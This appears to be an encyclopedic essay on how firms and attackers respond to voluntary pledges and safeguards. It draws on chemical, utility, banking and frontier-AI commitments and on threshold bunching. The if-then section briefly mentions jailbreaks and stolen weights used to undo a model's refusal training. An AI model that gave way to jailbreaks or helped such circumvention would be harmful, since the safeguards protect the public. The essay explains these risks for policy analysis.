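# How firms, criminals and attackers adapt to rules and safeguards built on voluntary commitments

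## Voluntary commitments and the actors who adapt to them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to follow a practice that no law required at the time. Banks have pledged to cut the emissions they finance, chemical makers have pledged to run safer plants, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have pledged to test them for dangerous abilities. Governments often broker these promises because companies can agree on a text within weeks, while legislation takes years. Many of the promises concern safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures to prevent harm, such as checks on buyers, filters against misuse of AI models, and network security controls.

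An adaptive actor is a person or organisation that changes its behaviour in response to a rule or safeguard. The term covers both the firm that makes a voluntary commitment and the criminal or attacker whom the safeguard is meant to stop. Discussions of AI policy often fail to distinguish the two, which causes problems because they have little in common. The firm has a name, customers and a reputation, and it knows what it promised, whereas the criminal promised nothing. A public ranking of how well firms keep their commitments may embarrass a poor performer into improving, but it has no effect on someone with a forged identity card.

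### One pledge, eight responses

Suppose ten firms sell an industrial chemical that can also be used in home-made explosives. Six publicly pledge to obtain proof of identity and a statement of purpose from anyone who orders more than five kilograms. The other four do not make the pledge. The sellers and their buyers can then respond in at least eight ways.

| Response | Who | What happens in the example |
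|---|---|---|
| Comply | Seller | Checks every large order and refuses the doubtful ones |
| Stay out | Seller | Never signs, and sells to anyone |
| Avoid | Seller | Sells the chemical in 4.9 kg drums, each as a separate order |
| Comply creatively | Seller | Accepts any scanned document as proof and any sentence as a purpose |
| Evade | Seller | Ships large orders unchecked and writes false records of the checks |
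| Rewrite the promise | Seller | Raises the level from 5 kg to 25 kg |
| Move elsewhere | Buyer | Orders from one of the four sellers outside the pledge |
| Defeat the safeguard | Buyer | Sets up a shell company with convincing papers |

Avoidance, creative compliance and evasion all end with the chemical in unknown hands, but they differ in how the seller treats the wording of the pledge. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, as the seller of 4.9 kg drums does. Creative compliance means satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as the seller with the worthless scans does. Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, as the seller with false records does. An auditor who compared files with shipments would catch the false records, would probably accept the worthless scans, and would have no reason to open a file on the small drums.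 More auditing therefore helps against evasion, while creative compliance calls for better wording and avoidance calls for a different threshold (the level at which a duty begins).

The sellers can change the pledge openly because they wrote it. A seller that has moved the level to 25 kg can still truthfully claim to keep its promise.

The buyers' responses need other remedies. Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another target, place, time or method after someone protects the original one. The remedy for it here is to get the remaining four sellers to screen as well. The shell company calls for a better check. Even perfect compliance by the six signatories might prevent very little if buyers can easily switch to a seller outside the pledge, so high compliance among firms is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

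### When keeping a promise pays

A simple sum captures the firm's choice between keeping its word and breaking it. The idea descends from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. Let *c* be the yearly cost of compliance, *p* the chance that someone catches a breach and the firm suffers for it, *F* the penalty, and *L* the value of the reputation it would lose. The firm complies when

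*c* < *p*(*F* + *L*)

Screening costs one of the six signatories £40,000 a year: £15,000 in staff time and £25,000 in lost profit from customers who dislike the questions and go to the four sellers that ask none. If the firm cheated, it would have a one in ten chance of being exposed in any year. A fine would cost it £300,000 and cancelled contracts another £200,000. The expected loss from cheating is 0.1 × £500,000, or £50,000 a year. This is more than screening costs, so the firm screens.

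For a purely voluntary promise, *F* is zero. The expected loss falls to 0.1 × £200,000, or £20,000, and the firm comes out £20,000 a year ahead by dropping the checks. Keeping them would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure, *p*, rose above one in five or the reputation at stake, *L*, were worth more than £400,000. Outsiders can rarely see whether a seller checks its buyers, which keeps *p* low, and a wholesaler unknown to the public has little reputation to lose.

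The cost of keeping the pledge also depends partly on who else has made it. If the four outsiders signed and kept it, most of the £25,000 in lost custom would return, *c* would drop towards £15,000, and the pledge would hold without a fine.

Heavier fines secure compliance less reliably than the inequality implies, because a firm has options other than complying or breaching. If *F* rises to £1 million, the expected loss from cheating rises to £120,000. But switching to 4.9 kg drums might cost £5,000 a year and would not breach anything, so a seller that compares all its options will switch.

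A recent American pledge is nearly a pure case of *F* = 0. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He did name agencies, among them the FBI, that could go after people who misuse the models, so attackers face a penalty that the signatories do not. The audits could still raise *p* if someone outside the companies sees the results.

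The inequality describes a firm that calculates, but many people do not. Some comply because they think the rule is right or because they have always worked that way. Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that belief in the legitimacy of the authorities predicted obedience better than fear of punishment did. Penalties can weaken such motives. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than a discourtesy to the staff.

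Both studies concern individuals, but a company combines people with different incentives, such as a sales manager on commission and a safety officer. Nobody inside the firm knows *p* precisely. The inequality is probably most useful where *c* is large, because conviction and habit are more likely to keep a firm compliant when the cost is small than when it threatens the business. Where *c* is close to zero because the firm was already doing what it later promised, its compliance is not evidence that the pledge changed anything.

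### The Lucas critique

Past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will act under a new pledge or rule, because they were responding to conditions that the rule changes. The economist Robert Lucas explained this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time relied on statistical models of the economy, built on data in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that it could reduce unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. But the old pattern depended on workers and firms not expecting the inflation. Once a government adopts inflation as a policy, they learn to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment fades.

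The chemical sellers could make the same mistake if they used past purchases to predict what screening will catch. Suppose police files accurately show that nine in ten purchases by bomb-makers exceeded five kilograms. Screening orders above that level would catch a smaller share, because the bomb-makers bought in bulk when nobody asked questions about bulk orders. Once the pledge takes effect, they can place two small orders instead.

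Lucas thought forecasters could still predict how people would respond to a new rule. He proposed modelling what people want and what constrains them, since those change less when a rule changes, and working out the new behaviour from there. How much people adjust is an empirical question. Some bomb-makers, for example, will never hear of the pledge, and others will be careless.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the related argument that when AI regulation sorts systems by risk, developers learn to design around the categories, for instance by splitting or rebranding a high-risk system, and harm moves to places with weaker monitoring. Paz recommends that regulators treat each rule as an intervention and explore its effects, for example by simulation, before relying on it. The paper is conceptual and contains no data, so it is useful as a list of things to look for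 but does not show how common they are.

### The if-then form

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have made many of their promises conditional. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development until they are.

In the primer's main example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy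 the model or even keep it.

An if-then commitment involves both kinds of adaptive actor, the developer and outside attackers. The developer usually designs the tests for the "if" and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. Because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, these tests only approximate the danger, and developers can allow for the error by acting when a model comes near the threshold rather than after it has clearly crossed it. The safeguards promised in the "then" have to withstand outsiders, who may try a jailbreak (a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its restrictions) or steal the weights and undo the model's training to refuse.

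Three companies had published policies of this kind by mid-2024, with varying precision. OpenAI committed to deploying only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after mitigation, and to continuing development only of those rated "high" or lower. Anthropic required stricter safety and security measures at each higher capability level. Google DeepMind defined the capability levels but decided case by case which mitigations each required. The less specific the "then" part of a commitment is, the harder it is for an outsider to show that the company has broken it, which lowers *p* in the inequality.

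The conditional form made agreement easier. People who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two could support the same text as people who thought they would never arrive, because the sceptics foresaw little expense beyond the tests. But the conditional form also makes the early record hard to interpret. According to the primer, no model in 2024 was capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of this kind, so a company that kept its commitment that year had paid for little besides evaluations. By Lucas's reasoning, its conduct then is a poor guide to what it will do when a model crosses the threshold and a rival is about to release a similar one.

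### From pledges to statutes, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, available in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presents their commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation. The companies made eight commitments, including testing by outside experts, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reports on significant new models. According to the full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4, and the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially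 the same issues.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a developer's public policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati firm G42, agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to setting thresholds for intolerable risk. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They could change their approaches later if they explained the changes publicly.

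Four more companies joined afterwards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for revisions, and companies have made some.

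Legislators then borrowed the format. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine texts, including state bills, the EU's code and the Seoul commitments. It found the same four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that goes further by requiring third-party evaluation. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*,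 described it as modelled on the California and New York laws.

Stricter proposals did worse. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In CSIS's reading, the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what industry already did. Companies were not the only influence, since many of the same academics and campaigners worked on several of the texts, and CSIS calls the process "coevolution". Still, a company that drafts a promise has some reason to expect its wording to reappear in a statute, and can take that into account when choosing the words.

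Companies have continued to make new promises alongside the laws. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, but they agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the French safety group CeSIA's objection that the agreement lacks teeth. The ten Dumfries House Principles followed less than a month later and grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories, along with Google and Nvidia, which had not signed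 in Paris.

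## Who signs, who stays out and who signs without acting

The effect of a voluntary pledge depends on who signs it and whether they then change their behavior, and a scheme can fall short on either count even if no one lies.

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without practising restraint oneself. If six of ten chemical sellers screen their buyers and the public comes to trust the whole trade, the other four share that trust without screening anyone. Adverse selection is a scheme's tendency to attract the members who most need its reputation and least meet its standard. A seller with a history of careless sales has more use for a membership badge than a seller with a clean record. Symbolic adoption means joining a scheme without changing the practices it covers. A symbolic adopter may comply creatively or falsify its records, but if nobody checks, it can carry on as before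 without doing either.

Free riding and symbolic adoption are things a firm does, whereas adverse selection concerns which firms join. Adverse selection need not involve bad faith, since a heavy polluter might join to learn from cleaner firms and then improve. A researcher with emissions data would look for different evidence of each of the three.

| Problem | Where the firm stands | What emissions data would show |
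|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Outside the scheme | Outsiders pollute as before while the industry's reputation recovers |
| Adverse selection | Inside | Members were dirtier than outsiders when they joined |
| Symbolic adoption | Inside | Members improve no faster than similar outsiders |

### Why pledges may bind the wrong firms

Critics argue that voluntary schemes bind those who need them least. Compliance costs money, so a firm that is far from complying has a reason to stay out. If outsiders cannot see who complies, the firm does even better by joining for the label and spending nothing on compliance.

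Suppose a scheme's label is worth £30,000 a year in goodwill, and meeting its standard would cost a clean plant £5,000 and a dirty one £80,000. If inspectors check every member, the clean plant joins and gains £25,000, while the dirty plant stays out because joining would lose it £50,000. If nobody checks, the dirty plant also joins, ignores the standard and keeps the whole £30,000. The dirty plant doesn't clean up in either case, but customers can use the label to tell the two plants apart only if inspectors check.

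Joining is less optional in practice than the argument assumes. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, recount how an American non-profit put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters in 1995, partly for failing to join a voluntary climate programme. Such pressure brings in firms that would rather stay out, and some of them will do the minimum. However, Nash points out in a study of trade-association codes that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining.

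In most industries, outsiders cannot see who complies, as the argument assumes. American chemical manufacturing is a partial exception, because since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from individual plants on their releases of toxic chemicals. Researchers used those reports to test the argument on the industry's own scheme.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than a hundred management practices but set no emission levels. Members chose their own targets and sent in a yearly self-assessment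 signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short during the 1990s.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size and industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

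Large companies, well-known companies and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to belong, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect. But members were dirtier than their peers and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This is evidence of adverse selection, although members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some of the estimates they improved more slowly. Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report lower emissions every year while improving more slowly than firms that had made no commitment.

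The theory of free riding does not easily explain the record of non-members. In one estimate, their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with less than 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards firms without the label, which would have sheltered members.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The finding that they did worse loses statistical significance when King and Lenox compare each firm with itself over time, although that test is weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. Self-selection may also distort the results, since firms that join a scheme may differ from the rest in ways that affect their pollution. If members had older equipment, for example, its effect would look like an effect of membership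 in a simple comparison.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. The method relies on the fact that a firm joins as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make the company more likely to join, but should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less than comparable plants of other firms, membership is the probable cause.

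The study found that plants of firms in Responsible Care released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase linked to membership equals roughly four years of that decline. The estimate would be too high if firms reacted to pressure in one state by moving dirty production to another. An earlier draft of the study, which used fewer plants, found an increase in only some of its tests and no average reduction in any. A cautious conclusion is that Responsible Care did not reduce members' toxic releases in its first decade and may have increased them.

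### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

Electricity companies volunteered for a different reason, which was to avoid legislation. In 1993 the Clinton administration promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000 and was considering tradable credits to limit them. The utilities' trade associations and the Department of Energy agreed on the Climate Challenge in 1994, and the department said openly that legislation might be unnecessary if the voluntary effort worked. Each utility wrote its own commitment for 2000. The department reviewed the utilities' reports but could not penalise anyone, and a utility could leave at any time.

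Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities. By March 1995, when Vice-President Al Gore attended a signing ceremony, 62 had joined. Another 21 joined later and 49 never did. The researchers first estimated what made a utility likely to join early, late or not at all, and then compared carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

Taken together, the participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than the utilities that stayed out. Early joiners did, but late joiners did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1% for early joiners, against 1.6% for all participants. The size of the effect is doubtful because in their worked example, an average utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a cut of 70%. The difference between the groups is better supported than either percentage.

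The utilities that joined early came from states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They spent more on dealings with regulators and were more often among the biggest sellers in their states. They had already invested more in air pollution controls than the others, so the promise cost them less, and they wanted credit for their cuts in case Congress later imposed limits. The late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined. By the time most of them signed, the department had announced that participants' pledges amounted to almost half of the cuts the country had promised at the 1992 Earth summit, so people would hardly notice if one more utility did nothing.

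This partly fits the claim that pledges bind those who need them least. The early joiners started nearer the goal, and the statistical correction for that depends on how well the researchers explained why firms joined. But early joiners also had the most to lose from regulation, and they appear to have made deeper cuts than similar firms outside the agreement. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners tolerated inactive members because quarrelling publicly or leaving might have ended the agreement and led to the law they were trying to prevent.

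### Schemes that changed behaviour

The usual example of a scheme that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox list several differences from Responsible Care. There were fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed the institute. Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

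The evidence for this success is a case study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to adopt such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from the commission's own rules or from alarm over the events of 1979.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises work by Lenox and Jennifer Nash on four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox offers expulsion as an explanation only speculatively, and with four programmes, some other difference between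 the industries could easily account for the pattern. The explanation is consistent with the calculation about the two plants, in which a dirty firm stays away from a label it would have to earn.

Responsible Care changed after these criticisms. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. The programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The findings about members' pollution only run to 2001, so they do not apply to the later version. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King listed outside checks among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law.

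### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The threat of expulsion works only while membership is worth having, and membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance stopped being worth having. The alliance began in April 2021 with United Nations backing and 43 banks, and eventually had more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions, and to set interim targets for 2030.

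Membership of the alliance soon became a liability in the United States. In October 2022 nineteen state attorneys general, most of them Republicans, demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their part in it. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, and the other five had followed by 7 January 2025. The biggest Canadian banks left later that month. In April the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to end it as a membership body and keep only its guidance.

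In the earlier inequality, *L* had turned negative for the American banks, because they now stood to lose business and political goodwill by keeping the promise. Each departure then made it harder for the remaining banks to stay, since refusing to finance an oil field achieves little if a former member lends the money instead.

The loss of the alliance may have had little effect on emissions. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez examined bank loans in 19 European countries and found that banks with more existing loans to polluting industries were more likely to make climate commitments. Banks that made commitments then changed their lending no differently from banks that had made none. This is adverse selection followed by symbolic adoption, much as in Responsible Care. Some departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, so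 leaving the alliance doesn't prove that a bank changed its lending either.

### Sixteen AI companies and the White House commitments

The fullest test of which AI companies kept their promises covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. For example, the three indicators for protecting model weights are whether a company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

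Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned the point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two agreed on about 76% of their initial scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Their disagreements suggest that the vague wording of the commitments left much open to interpretation.

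The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

This resembles the Climate Challenge, but the date of signing may explain little of the gap. Six of the seven July companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, and those six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The September group included firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business is not building frontier models and to whom some of the commitments hardly applied. The gap could therefore reflect what the companies do, or how many people they employ to write safety documents,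 rather than how sincerely they signed.

Securing model weights had the lowest score of any commitment, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would also score zero. Companies have a reason for such a policy, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish what they were doing. Wang and colleagues accept these limits but note that, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably say more without danger.

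The scores can also overstate compliance. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such models received full marks. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed what they did. It is better evidence that outsiders cannot see who complies, which symbolic adoption depends on.

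### A model in which pledges work

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory to study what would happen if broken pledges had consequences. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, they modelled a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, or the two share it if they finish together. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

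The researchers' examples use a prize of 10,000, a race that takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, and a careless developer that moves one and a half times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 60%, a developer's average payoffs per round are roughly as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is careless** | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose carelessness and get 31 each, when they could have had 51 each by being safe. With these numbers, private and joint interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, self-interest is enough to make developers careful, and below it both do better by taking the risk.

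Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge, before the race, to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both agree to it. The rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that pledges and then skips precautions, which slows that developer down. A rival that punishes also loses some speed. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment.

The researchers calculated which behaviour would spread in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. In the lower part of the range where interests conflict, the dominant strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge if the rival has made it too, and punish a rival that breaks it. Developers using this strategy drop their precautions against a rival that will not pledge. Staying out then brings no free-riding advantage, because the developer that stays out no longer faces a slower, safer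 competitor. Punishment works against developers that sign and then cheat, but some of them survive where punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

The model also provides an argument for keeping pledges voluntary. If a regulator punished every developer that skipped precautions, it would also suppress risk-taking in races where the danger is low and both sides gain from speed. Under a voluntary pledge, developers in such races decline to sign. The regulator therefore does not need to know the level of risk in advance, which it rarely does early in a technology's life.

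That argument depends on how the model counts harm. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but doesn't harm bystanders, so "low risk" means low risk to the companies. If an accident with an AI system could injure the public, developers might decline to pledge in a race that everyone else would want them to slow down. The model also assumes that a breach comes to light and that someone can punish it, and neither was true of the White House commitments.

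*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) gives further reason for caution. The experiment tested pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation on human participants, separately and in combination. Participants proposed their own emissions targets, and in some versions they paid a penalty for missing them. Overall, the agreements did not reduce emissions. A penalty for breaking a promise can have little effect when people choose what to promise, since the easiest way to avoid it is to promise less. In Han and colleagues' model nobody can do this, because the only available pledge is to be safe in every round.

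### The antitrust obstacle

In the model, a developer can slow down a rival that breaks its commitment. Real companies that tried this would risk breaking antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason the chemical industry's association had so little power over its members. Lenox adds that firms may not jointly boycott a competitor or raise its costs to make it join a scheme, which leaves expulsion as the main sanction against members and no sanction against firms that never joined.

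US competition law does not prohibit industry codes as such. The FTC, which enforces that law alongside the Justice Department, has published an account of how enforcers became more receptive to self-regulation as they came to appreciate its benefits. An agreement to test products before sale is fairly easy to defend on those grounds, but an agreement to release products later or develop them more slowly is harder to defend because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply.

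AI companies met this problem in September 2026, after the leaders of several of them publicly supported slowing down AI development. On 18 September, subscribers to their chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since executives can separately express the same opinion without making a deal. But defendants pay their lawyers even if the claim fails, and American antitrust law lets successful private claimants recover three times their losses.

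The companies had expected the difficulty but disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

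Without such guidance, a company is probably safest making its promise alone and leaving any penalty to an outside body. But a developer that promises restraint regardless of what its rivals do is in the weak position of the safe developer facing a careless one. If it makes its promise conditional on its rivals' promises, the arrangement begins to look like the agreement the subscribers allege.

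## Staying just inside a threshold or definition

A firm can keep its pledge and still avoid most of the burden, because nearly every duty has a cutoff. For example, if a pledge requires checks on drums of an industrial chemical starting at 5 kg, a seller can ship 4.9 kg drums without breaking it. Laws with thresholds create the same incentive, and most of the evidence comes from laws because they leave better records than pledges do.

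A sharp threshold encourages people to stay just below it because the cost of a duty jumps there while the danger barely changes. Suppose an identity check costs a seller £60 in staff time and lost custom, and is required for an order of 5.1 kg but not for one of 4.9 kg. Cutting 200 grams from the larger order saves the seller £60. Cutting an 8 kg order to 4.9 kg would also avoid the check, but the seller would lose 3.1 kg of sales, which is probably too much. People therefore adjust the cases nearest the threshold first, and move them only just below it because going further saves nothing more.

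Economists call this excess of cases next to a threshold bunching. To measure it, a researcher counts the cases in narrow bands, fits a smooth curve through the bands well away from the threshold, and uses the curve to estimate how many cases would fall next to the threshold without bunching. If the estimate is 40 orders between 4.8 and 5 kg and the records contain 130, the excess is 90, and there should be a gap just above 5 kg where those orders would otherwise have been.

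Bunching just inside a threshold can be detected without confessions or inspections, but it may have causes other than the rule. Quantities of a chemical may cluster at five kilograms, for example, simply because manufacturers sell it in sacks of that size. Bunching is much stronger evidence of a response to the rule if it shifts when the threshold changes.

### Planning or defeating the purpose

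Bunching also doesn't show that anyone did wrong. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described creative compliance as using the law to escape legal control without breaking its rules. This description covers both the seller of 4.9 kg drums, who avoids the rule, and the seller who accepts worthless scans as proof of identity.

McBarnet and Whelan drew heavily on company accounts. Before 1989, British law generally treated a company as a subsidiary if its parent held more than half the equity shares or could appoint most of its directors. A group could therefore control a company but keep the company's debts out of the group's accounts by holding exactly half the shares and appointing half the directors, but giving its own directors more votes. The Companies Act 1989 based the board test on directors' votes rather than their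 number, and added a looser test of whether the parent exercised a "dominant influence".

One way to tell legitimate planning from creative compliance is to ask whether the thing the rule was meant to prevent still happens. If checks apply to sales of more than five kilograms, a seller can avoid them by never supplying anyone with more than that, and no unchecked buyer gets a large quantity. A seller who splits a 20 kg order into small drums also avoids the checks, but the buyer still gets 20 kg. Similarly, a firm that stays at 49 employees because a duty begins at 50 really is small, whereas an owner who divides 80 employees between two companies still has 80 employees.

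The test works less well when a rule has several purposes or reflects a political compromise. Legislators may have set a threshold at 50 employees because they lacked the votes for 20, and a firm with 49 is then only using an exemption they agreed to. The test also reveals little about intent, since a firm may land just inside a line by accident. Even a firm that aims for the line may do no harm.

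### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standards set targets that became easier in steps as cars got heavier. Under the 2010 targets, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kg had to travel 16.0 km on a litre, while one weighing 1,266 kg had to travel only 13.0 km. A 1,250 kg car that travelled 14 km on a litre therefore missed its target. Its maker could improve the engine, or it could add 16 kg of equipment and meet the easier target with a car that burned slightly more fuel. Adding more weight would not lower the target again until the car reached 1,516 kg.

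*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) shows that cars became heavier in response to Japan's fuel-economy standards, which set lower targets for heavier cars. Cars clustered at the weights where the target dropped, and when the government moved those steps, the clusters moved too. Buyers' preferences for certain weights would not explain that shift. A draft of the study put the share of vehicles bunched at the steps at 10%.

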